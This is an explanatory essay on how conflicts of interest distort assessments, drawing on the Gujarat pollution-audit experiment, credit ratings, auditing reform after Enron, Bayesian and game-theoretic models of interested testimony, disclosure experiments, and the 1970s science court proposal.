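The re-checks did not show the same cluster just below the limit, so neither of two innocent explanations accounts for it. If plants were cleaning up only as much as the law requires, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet, the re-checks would have shown the cluster too.

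Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones, since the same firms behaved differently depending on who had chosen and paid them.

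About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of this reduction came from cleaner waste water, and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This makes sense because an honest report was much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in less than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

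The reform's effect on pollution is less certain than its effect on the reports. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

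### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants and might have been uninformative, since some of the changes probably work only in combination. If a central fund had paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, plants would have chosen lenient ones. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, an honest auditor would have lost money on every plant. If they had raised the fee without adding re-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

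Two comparisons give clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their clients had recently had a surprise re-check. Neither comparison was randomised, so the differences might have other causes, but both suggest that auditors responded to the chance of someone checking their work.

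Gujarat's auditors also differed from the sincerely biased people psychologists have studied, because someone who reports a reading without taking one knows the report is false. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that payment by the client can corrupt an assessor, and that changing the terms can largely undo this, when the fraud is deliberate and a second measurement can expose it. It is weaker evidence about an accountant who sincerely comes to share a client's view of a doubtful debt. Re-checks would help less in her case, because a second accountant might disagree for good reasons. Random assignment and central payment might help more, since she would have no client to please, but the experiment didn't test this.

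### Credit ratings before and after borrowers paid

Credit rating agencies provide evidence from a field where verdicts depend on judgement. When a company borrows by selling bonds, an agency grades how likely it is to repay, and a better grade lets the company pay less interest. Investors used to pay for these grades. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

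For four years, Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After issuers began to pay, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy or in bond markets should have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why the difference disappeared.

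The rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues calculate that it lowered the interest rate by around 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. But the rise occurred only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because the bond was likely to bring a high fee or because its credit quality was low and the issuer badly needed a better grade.

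This shows that S&P's ratings changed when the payer changed, but it doesn't show that they got worse, since S&P may have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) defends this reading. It argues that companies give more private information to an agency they have hired, and reports that after the switch, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies also predicted higher future profits.

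The two findings are compatible, because hiring an agency might make an issuer more open with it and also make the agency more eager to please. The data from the 1970s can't easily separate these effects, because a company with a weak credit record has both the most to explain and the most to gain from a generous agency. Still, the episode counts against the view that client payment always makes an assessment less useful.

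Investors who pay for ratings aren't neutral either. An investor who owns a company's bonds wants them to keep a high rating, while one who has bet against the company wants a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. Changing who pays may therefore replace one stake with another, unless the new payer has no interest in the result.

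### Ratings before the crash of 2008

Bond issuers also shop for ratings. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how generous each agency is towards a given company, and finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favour their issuer. The pattern is strongest for bonds with only one rating. Issuers often delay a less favourable rating until after they sell the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but investors weren't entirely fooled, since they demanded more interest on them.

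The same study found more ratings shopping for complex bonds, which are harder to rate. Agencies disagree more about such bonds, so a client has more to gain from asking several agencies. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold many complex securities built from bundles of mortgages and other loans. The agencies rated many of them as very safe, and large numbers then failed.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies that link inflated ratings to an agency's business interests. Griffin and Tang studied two teams at one agency. One team rated securities built from bundles of debt and worked closely with the business side, and the other monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid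 by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Critics of issuer-paid ratings often cite individual disasters. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* reports that the three largest agencies, all paid by issuers, still rated Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers investment grade days before the companies filed for bankruptcy. These cases are weaker evidence than the comparisons between agencies, because an agency with no conflict of interest can also miss a collapse.

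Issuers began paying for ratings more than 30 years before the 2008 crisis, so payment alone can't explain what went wrong. Some of Moody's employees told Congress that the firm's culture changed after it became a public company, when managers began to emphasise revenue and market share. If they were right, payment by issuers was a long-standing weakness that did more damage once managers cared more about growth and the products became harder to judge.

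### Enron and the reform of auditing

In 2000, the SEC proposed restricting the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients. Kenneth Lay, the chairman of Enron, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, to defend Arthur Andersen, which both audited Enron and advised it. He argued that Andersen's wider role was valuable to the investing public. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues report that the letter was written for Lay by David Duncan, the Andersen partner who led Enron's audit.

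Enron later cut its reported profits by $650 million and soon collapsed. Other Andersen clients had larger errors in their accounts. Waste Management had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide the true figures. WorldCom cut its reported profits by $9 billion.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish failures. The act made chief executives and finance chiefs personally accountable for their companies' financial statements. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years.

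Moore, Tetlock and colleagues consider these changes inadequate, above all because the company under audit still pays its auditor. The ban leaves out tax services, and the new board can grant exemptions. A new partner can come from the same firm, so the firm has as much reason as ever to keep the client. Three former SEC chairmen had supported requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

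Under one proposal, a company would hire an audit firm for a fixed term, perhaps five years, without the power to dismiss it, and would then have to choose a different firm. The auditor would sell the company nothing else. Opponents reply that a new firm needs time to learn a company's books and may miss things a familiar auditor would notice. Research on whether compulsory rotation improves audits is mixed. Another proposal, by Joshua Ronen, would replace the legal requirement for an audit with insurance against inaccurate accounts. The insurers would hire the auditors and would want strict ones, because they would have to pay if the accounts turned out to be wrong.

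### Whether an auditor can be independent of a paying client

Five years before the act, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in MIT Sloan Management Review that moral appeals and threats of punishment were unlikely to remove auditors' bias. If the client's interests influence how an auditor reads the accounts, she never makes a dishonest decision that a penalty could deter. She also knows the people at the client who would suffer from a critical report, but not the investors who would suffer from a lenient one. They concluded that independence is psychologically impossible as long as companies hire, pay and dismiss their own auditors. They listed several possible reforms, including a ban on selling other services to audit clients and the appointment of auditors by an outside body, but didn't claim to know which would be best.

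Before Enron's collapse, Bazerman and Lowenstein told the SEC in their statement *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of relying on better training or stronger sanctions. They mentioned that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had held investments in companies the firm audited, even though the partners knew regulators would check. This is an odd example for an argument about unconscious bias, since the partners were breaking a clear rule.

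"Impossible" is too strong, because the experiments on bias measure averages and some auditors may resist a client's influence. The results from Gujarat partly support the argument, since auditors became much more truthful when someone other than the client chose and paid them. But paying for accuracy also appeared to help, which suggests that rewards and penalties can do some good, at least against deliberate falsehood.

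Studies of real audits give the strongest reason to doubt that being paid by the client biases an assessor. In 2002 Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam examined auditors' warnings that a company might not survive the coming year. Clients dislike these warnings because they can frighten off lenders, so an auditor with a valuable consulting contract to protect would be tempted to withhold them. But DeFond and his colleagues found no sign that higher fees for other services made auditors less willing to warn. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from an angry client.

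This explanation is plausible for such warnings. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after a clean audit, its investors know who to sue. An auditor who accepts a slightly generous valuation runs a much smaller risk, because nobody may ever notice. Lawsuits had also become less of a threat since 1995, when Congress limited what accounting firms could owe in securities fraud cases. Some other studies did find that high consulting fees biased auditors.

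The study also compared auditors who earned a lot from consulting with auditors who earned little, but the client had chosen and paid all of them. If this had made every auditor somewhat lenient, the comparison would not have revealed it. The result is therefore good evidence that consulting fees did little harm to one important kind of opinion, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of letting clients choose and pay their auditors. Testing that effect would require auditors whom someone else had chosen, as in Gujarat, and hardly any American companies have their accounts audited that way.

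*A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing* (Nelson, 2005) describes auditors as weighing reasons to give in to a client against reasons to resist. On this view, client payment does the least damage where mistakes soon come to light and the assessor has a reputation to lose. Even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seem to have charged somewhat higher prices, but the higher prices were far too weak an incentive to keep auditors honest across the market. Nelson also complains that policymakers passed many of the new rules with little regard for the existing research.

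### Why the arrangement survives

Gujarat's audits went on for more than a decade although everyone involved thought they were unreliable. Plants got a cheap report, auditors got paid for little work, and the people who lived with the pollution had no part in the transaction. Companies in the state challenged the system in court, but they wanted to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never acted on them.

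Moore, Tetlock and colleagues have a more general explanation, which they call issue cycling. An industry lobbies for rules that suit it and defends them as good for the public, so that people who might object take little notice. Eventually some firms go too far, and investors or customers lose a lot of money. Public anger forces politicians to act. When the anger fades, the industry resumes its lobbying and looks for loopholes in the new law.

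The industry usually has the advantage because a few accounting firms each have much more at stake than any one of the millions of investors. An investor who spent months campaigning for better audits would do all the work but share the benefit with everyone else. Politicians are also reluctant to change a system that seems to work, since voters blame them more for harm caused by a new law than for harm caused by keeping an old one.

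The history of American auditing fits this account fairly well. In 1978 the SEC made companies disclose what else they bought from their auditors, but it dropped the requirement in 1982. When Levitt proposed his restrictions in 2000, 46 members of Congress wrote or called to question them, and some threatened the SEC's funding. The five largest accounting firms had given those 46 members millions of dollars in campaign contributions. Levitt settled for a weaker rule that let auditors keep selling consulting as long as companies disclosed the fees. He later called this the biggest mistake of his time in office.

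The firms' lobbying spending followed the same pattern. The five largest firms together spent $6.0 million in 1999, $9.0 million in 2000 and $5.9 million in 2001. The four that remained after Andersen's collapse spent $8.0 million in 2002, while Congress was working on Sarbanes-Oxley, and $5.2 million the next year.

The theory was developed to explain a history that was already known, and it doesn't predict how long a cycle will last or how far a reform will go. Lobbying also doesn't show that the lobbyists were wrong. Some accountants sincerely believed that advising a company helped a firm understand its books better, and the experiments on self-serving bias suggest that many accountants with consulting income would have believed this.

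Reform can also happen without a scandal. The Gujarat regulator, which had helped run the experiment, approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, one of the study's funders. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that new guidelines in 2015 required the random assignment of auditors to plants. Both organisations have an interest in showing that research they supported changed policy. But the regulator did have a direct measurement of how often its auditors were wrong, which Levitt lacked in 2000.

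## How much to believe an interested source

Few assessors work under rules like the new ones in Gujarat. Most people who need to know whether a product is safe still depend on someone with a stake in the answer, and must decide how much to believe that person. They can go wrong by ignoring the stake or by treating it as proof that the person is mistaken.

### When a speaker's stake is relevant

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock disagrees with introductions to logic, which typically class the *argumentum ad hominem*, a reply that attacks the speaker, as a fallacy. He thinks there is no such fallacy. One variety of the reply alleges that the speaker has a self-interested motive for their position. By the textbook standard, anyone who answers a manufacturer's safety claim by pointing to its profits has committed a fallacy. Many people would also object to that answer,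 on the grounds that a claim should be judged on its merits, whoever makes it.

Scientific American reports the philosopher Douglas Walton's view that attacks on the arguer are usually fallacious, but can be legitimate when the criticism bears on the point at issue. An earlier article, *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993), examines attacks which claim that someone's personal situation makes it inappropriate for them to argue as they do. A father who smokes may look foolish when he tells his son not to, but his habit has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

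A speaker's stake in a claim matters when the listener has to take her word for it. Suppose an engineer who owns shares in the company that makes a beam publishes her measurements and her calculation that the beam will hold. Once another engineer has checked the calculation, her shares give him no further reason to doubt it. If she says only that she has tested the beam and it is safe, her word is all the evidence he has, so her shares affect how much he should believe her.

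Listeners can check most technical arguments only in part. If an interested source says that a beam held in 400 tests, a listener can judge how reassuring 400 successes are, but he has to trust that the number is right and that the source left out no failures.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Much of what experts say to support their views is "esoteric", meaning the novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. A well-coached witness who answers every objection, when the other expert answers none, can seem to her to know more even if he doesn't.

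Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence that the novice might use: whether other experts agree, what third parties think of the two experts' competence, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before. Interests are often among the easiest to find out about. If the novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice is justified in trusting the second expert more.

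An expert's bias gives a listener a reason to put less weight on what the expert says, but no reason to believe the opposite. A company that benefits from calling its product safe would probably also call it safe if it really were safe.

Arguments about a speaker's interests are also easy to abuse. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that a listener's unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even when the listener recognises that it is irrelevant.

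### How far a verdict should change a belief

The listener needs to know how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies her prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio.

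Suppose a buyer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so her odds are 1 to 1. A disinterested assessor calls 90% of safe systems safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. An interested assessor calls 98% of safe systems safe, but also 70% of unsafe ones.

| | Disinterested assessor | Interested assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a safe system safe | 90% | 98% |
| Calls an unsafe system safe | 20% | 70% |
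| Likelihood ratio of "safe" | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Buyer's belief that the system is safe, after "safe" | 82% | 58% |
| Buyer's belief that the system is safe, after "unsafe" | 11% | 6% |

Suppose the interested assessor judges 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, and gives a verdict of "safe" to 98 of the safe systems and 70 of the unsafe ones. Of those 168 favourable verdicts, 98 are correct, which gives the 58%.

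The interested assessor rejects fewer safe systems than a disinterested one, but his approval is weak evidence of safety because he would probably have approved an unsafe system too. If an assessor approved everything, his approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would give the buyer no reason to change her estimate of the system's safety.

The percentages in the table are invented, but we can do a rough calculation with real ones from the pollution audits in Gujarat. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for fine particles, while re-checks found that only 41% did. Even if the auditors passed every plant that met the limit, they must also have passed about 88% of those that didn't. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore at most about 1.13, so a pass could raise the probability that a plant met the limit from 41% to no more than 44%.

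A disinterested assessor's verdict is weaker evidence when the maker can shop around for a pass. If a maker can try three such assessors, 49% of unsafe products will get a pass, as will nearly all safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 4.5 to about 2, so a published pass raises the buyer's belief that the product is safe to 67% instead of 82%. The buyer therefore needs to know who chose the assessor and whether she would have heard about a failure.

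### Admissions against interest

The last row of the table shows that a verdict of "unsafe" is more convincing from the interested assessor. He calls 30% of unsafe systems unsafe but only 2% of safe ones, so he is 15 times as likely to call a system unsafe if it is. The disinterested assessor calls 80% of unsafe systems unsafe and 10% of safe ones, a ratio of 8. An admission against interest is therefore the most informative verdict either assessor can give, though it is rare.

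Goldman cites research showing how rare such admissions can be. A 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of the reports with drug company sponsors. A reader learns little from another favourable report that a company paid for, but should take notice of an unfavourable one. These percentages don't give a likelihood ratio, because nobody knows how many of the drugs deserved criticism.

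An admission carries this weight only if it goes against the speaker's interest. A manufacturer who warns that a cleaning product is too strong for amateurs may be advertising it. People may also give an admission too much credit. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, cites research which found that managers seem more credible, at least for a while, after they disclose bad news about future earnings. A shrewd speaker could therefore concede a small fault to win trust for a larger claim. The listener should believe the concession, but judge the larger claim as she would have without it.

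### Whether more experts help

A company whose assessor nobody trusts may hire several more. If each has the same likelihood ratio of 1.4 and their mistakes are independent, the buyer can multiply the ratios. Two favourable verdicts would raise her belief to 66% and five to 84%, slightly higher than one favourable verdict from the disinterested assessor would raise it.

Independence is hard to find, however. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is wrong, so are all his followers, so counting them adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to prove that a second expert's agreement is evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. If she heard his reasons, looked for weaknesses he had missed and found none, her agreement would still be evidence.

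Assessors who depend on the same client tend to make the same mistakes, so a buyer who multiplied their ratios would become far too confident. Goldman worries even more about a bias that an entire field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and an outsider would find this very hard to notice.

Alvin Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day everyone in the city will be able to see whether the forecast was right. An expert who often gets such forecasts right must know something about the subject. Track records help less with safety claims, since an unsafe product may go years without an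 accident.

### What an interested party can convey when nobody can check

The assessors in the table have fixed habits, but real speakers choose their words with the listener's reaction in mind. Economists have studied how this changes what a listener can learn. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of their theories assume either that speakers can say anything they like or that they can withhold information but can't lie.

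The best-known theory of the first kind comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In a simple example, a product's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the assessor knows it. The buyer wants to estimate it correctly, while the assessor wants her estimate to be 10 points too high. If she believed exact figures, he would add 10 to every score. She would foresee this and subtract 10, so he would add 20, and she would soon have no reason to believe any exact figure.

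He can still tell her something if he is vague. Suppose he calls scores below 30 "poor" and all others "good". When she hears "poor", her best estimate is 15, the middle of that range, and when she hears "good", it is 65. If the score is 20, he wants her to think it is 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he honestly says "poor". If the score is 35, he wants her to think it is 45, which is closer to 65, so he honestly says "good". The dividing line has to be at 30 because at that score he wants her estimate to be 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65.

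The assessor tells the truth in this arrangement, but the buyer learns only which of two categories the product belongs to. He could credibly use three categories if he wanted to mislead her by 5 points, and seven if he wanted to mislead her by 1 point. If he wanted to mislead her by 25 points or more, she would learn nothing from what he said. Crawford and Sobel show that this kind of vagueness is general in such situations, and that under some further assumptions the listener does better when the two parties' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof of one of their theorems, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

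The model is too pessimistic about interested sources because it assumes they feel no discomfort about misleading people. But it also assumes that the listener knows exactly what the speaker wants and that the speaker knows the truth, which makes it too optimistic. An assessor with a self-serving bias may sincerely believe the product deserves the higher score.

### When silence gives the answer away

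The listener is in a much stronger position if the speaker can hide results but can't falsify them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may then learn all the relevant information from a single interested party.

Suppose each company has a certificate of its product's true score, and can publish it or say nothing. If buyers assumed that the products of silent companies scored 50 on average, every company with a higher score would publish. Buyers would then realise that the silent companies had scores below 50, and lower their estimate to 25. Companies with scores between 25 and 50 would now publish too. This continues until every company except the very worst gains by publishing. A sceptical buyer can skip these steps and treat silence as a score of zero.

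The result depends on conditions that often fail. If nobody can verify the certificate, the listener is back with Crawford and Sobel's vague categories.

She also needs to know what the speaker knows. Suppose half the companies never tested their products, and buyers can't tell which. A silent company may then have nothing to hide, so assuming the worst would be unfair to it. If buyers estimate correctly, they will credit silent companies with a score of about 41, so every company that tested its product and scored lower can safely keep quiet. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) study a general model of such situations in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* and find that full truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows.

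The listener must also be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many listeners weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they received repeated feedback.

Finally, the listener has to know what to ask for, as the FDA did with the antidepressant trials and the journals' readers did not. Rules that require companies to register tests in advance, and to say when they haven't run one, therefore help create the conditions Milgrom and Roberts describe. But the choice of tests may mislead even a listener who sees every result, as the prosecutor's choice misled the judge. Milgrom and Roberts also find that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for some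 of the listener's ignorance.

### Telling the listener about the conflict

If listeners need to know a speaker's interests, an obvious remedy is to make speakers disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort and leaves the decision to the listener. Cain notes that US Senator Philip Hart argued in 1975 that disclosure was a sufficient response to conflicts of interest in politics, because voters could decide for themselves whether a conflict had influenced an official.

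Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. They assigned 147 students to be either estimators or advisers. An estimator saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed what the coins were worth. She earned $5 if her guess was within 50 cents of the true value, less if it was further off, and nothing if it was off by more than $5. Before guessing, she read a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely and knew that its value was between $10 and $30.

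In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimators knew this. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50. Estimators in one of these two groups knew nothing about the conflict. In the other, a note in large bold type under each suggestion said that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. All the advisers also privately recorded their own best estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. The table shows averages for the six jars, whose true average value was $18.16.

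| | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed, and advisers whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $7 more. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't know, too little to offset the $4 increase in the advice. The estimators who knew made significantly less accurate guesses and earned less, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

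The students tended to undervalue the coin jars, so moderately inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain describes a second experiment that largely avoids this problem. 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, none of which had sold for much more than $200,000, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,138 on average when the conflict was undisclosed and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

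When the estimators knew about the conflict of interest, they discounted the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice was also about $19,000 higher. Their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. Their average estimate was not significantly higher than without disclosure, so the evidence that disclosure reduced their earnings is stronger than the evidence that it raised their estimates.

### Why disclosure can backfire

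An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate more to make up for it. She may also feel less guilty about it because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain and colleagues, 2011) examines both responses, calling the first strategic exaggeration and the second moral licensing.

Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after suggesting an answer that was either 50% too high or 50% too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

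From a disclosure statement, a listener usually learns that the assessor has a stake, but not how often he calls unsafe systems safe. Without a figure for that, such as 70%, even a listener with perfect self-control can't tell how far to discount his verdict.

### Where disclosure helps

Later experiments suggest that people judge interested advice better than earlier ones implied. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) describes two online studies with 626 and 555 Americans. In one scenario, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the recommendation less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the speaker cared about them. Across three scenarios, their average answers had correlations of 0.94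 or more with the predictions of a model of rational inference.

This is good evidence that people understand how incentives affect advice. But the advisers were imaginary, so they couldn't respond to the disclosure by exaggerating, which is what made disclosure harmful in the coin-jar experiment. Each participant also saw all four bonuses, which made them easy to compare, whereas a patient usually hears one recommendation from one doctor. The study had no correct answer, so it could measure only whether people's trust changed in the right way.

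Advisers don't always respond badly to disclosing a conflict of interest, as Sunita Sah's experiments on professional norms showed. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and norms can limit the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying on purpose, and that disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in settings such as medicine. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he co-wrote the original study, but readers can check the point about realism by looking at how each experiment was set up.

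It also applies to his own coin-jar experiments. The advisers' private estimates were nearly the same whether or not they had disclosed the conflict, so most of the extra exaggeration must have been deliberate. The results therefore show more about advisers who knowingly exaggerate than about those who have come to believe what suits them. The advisers were also anonymous and had no career to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to think about their reputations. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

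Cain does expect disclosure to help people who know from experience how much to discount an interested source's claims, such as institutional investors, experienced lawyers and managers in government agencies. A regulator who has read hundreds of reports from the same kind of assessor, and has seen how the products turned out, can estimate how often such an assessor approves something unsafe. A first-time house buyer can't judge an estate agent this way, however prominently the agent discloses the commission.

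## Separating the advocates from the judges

A house buyer who can't tell how far to discount one agent's advice might learn more by hearing two agents with opposite interests argue, while someone with no stake decides who is right. Courts work roughly like this. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested that technical disputes could too, in a *Science* article called "Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment".

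Kantrowitz wanted the institution to rule only on questions of fact and leave politicians to decide what to do. Scientists who had taken a position would argue the case, and other scientists would judge it. The institution would then publish its findings. Under this arrangement, the inventor of a drug can contribute everything she knows, because nobody has to pretend that she is neutral.

Kantrowitz (1995) gave a reason for the first rule in a later essay, *The Separation of Facts and Values*. He argued that people who both state the facts and choose the policy will be tempted to shade the facts to suit it, especially when their audience has no first-hand knowledge. He also wanted scientists to accept a new norm that anyone who advises the public on a policy question should be ready to answer expert opponents' questions in public.

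### The science court of 1976

President Ford's administration set up a task force to work out the details. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had made a similar proposal, recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) how he and Kantrowitz drafted most of the task force's 1976 report. Mazur used nuclear power to explain what the judges would and wouldn't decide. They could say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but they would have no special authority to say how many cancers a country should accept in return for electricity.

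Under the task force's procedure, a case manager for each side would submit a list of factual statements, and the judges would remove any that expressed a preference about policy. Each side would then say which of the other's statements it accepted. The court would publish the accepted statements at once as agreed facts. The disputed ones would go to a public hearing, where each side could cross-examine the other.

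Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, describes the judges as impartial, competent scientists from disciplines adjacent to the dispute but not involved in it. They would publish an opinion on each disputed statement, or say that nobody yet knew enough to decide and suggest research that might help. According to Martin (1977), in *Proposed "Science Court"*, their findings would stand only until new evidence appeared.

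A journalist coined the name "science court" in a mocking article, and Mazur thinks it did lasting harm to the idea because it suggested an authority that could dictate scientific truth. Still, about 250 people attended a meeting on the proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president that month. His science advisers had other priorities, and the national trial never took place.

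### The Minnesota power line

Minnesota came closest to using the procedure in a real dispute. Two electricity cooperatives were building a 430-mile high-voltage line from a coal-fired power station in North Dakota across farmland in western Minnesota. MinnPost's *In the 1970s, some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) describes how the farmers fought the line at government hearings and in the courts, then turned to more confrontational protests when they lost.

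Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court to examine whether the power line was dangerous, but the two sides never agreed on its terms and it never met. In December 1977, the protesters' newsletter still carried articles calling for a science court and a halt to construction, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*. Mains (1983) concluded in *The Minnesota power-line wars* that the state's elaborate mediation efforts had mostly taught "lessons on what not to do".

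Mazur noticed that each time someone tried such a procedure, the side losing the political fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be pushed. A utility that already has its permits has little to gain from a hearing and could lose a great deal. A science court with no power to summon anyone is therefore most likely to fail when the stronger party has something to hide.

The Minnesota dispute was also partly about who should bear the burden of supplying other people's electricity. Even a finding that the line was perfectly safe would not have explained why it had to cross a particular farmer's field.

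### Whether the judges are needed

Mazur tested the opening stage in a similar dispute in New York State. Two scientists, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, had warned that the electromagnetic fields around power lines might be harmful. Mazur sent a list of their claims to their scientific opponents, who replied that the claims were too vague to test. Becker and Marino rewrote them, and their opponents agreed that the new list was much better. The two sides had been arguing for three years with almost no direct contact, and each had misunderstood some of the other's views.

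Other small trials, mostly run by Kantrowitz at universities, covered the leaked chemicals at Love Canal in New York and the "Star Wars" plan for missile defence. Mazur says that in all of them the opponents disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. No one could settle the remaining disagreements, usually because the necessary data didn't exist. Mazur therefore came to think the procedure could do without judges. A referee could help the two sides list their agreements and disagreements for policymakers to use.

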